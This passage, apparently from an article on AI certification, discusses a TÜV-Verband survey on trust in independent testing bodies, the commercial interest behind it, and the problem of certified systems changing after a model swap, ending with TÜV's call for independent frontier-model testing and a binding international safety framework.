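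The TÜV-Verband supports its case with a survey in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary certification by independent bodies important. About 55% trusted independent testing organisations most to check AI reliably, while 6% trusted manufacturers most. The TÜV organisations sell such tests, so the figures are partly advertising. They also show only what people want from a certificate, not whether it finds faults.

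Certified systems can also change. If the supplier of a police force's software replaces the language model a month after certification, someone has to decide whether the old result still counts, and the certifier may not have access to the new model. In *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the TÜV-Verband and the TÜV AI.Lab call for independent tests of the most advanced models, more testing expertise and a binding international safety framework.
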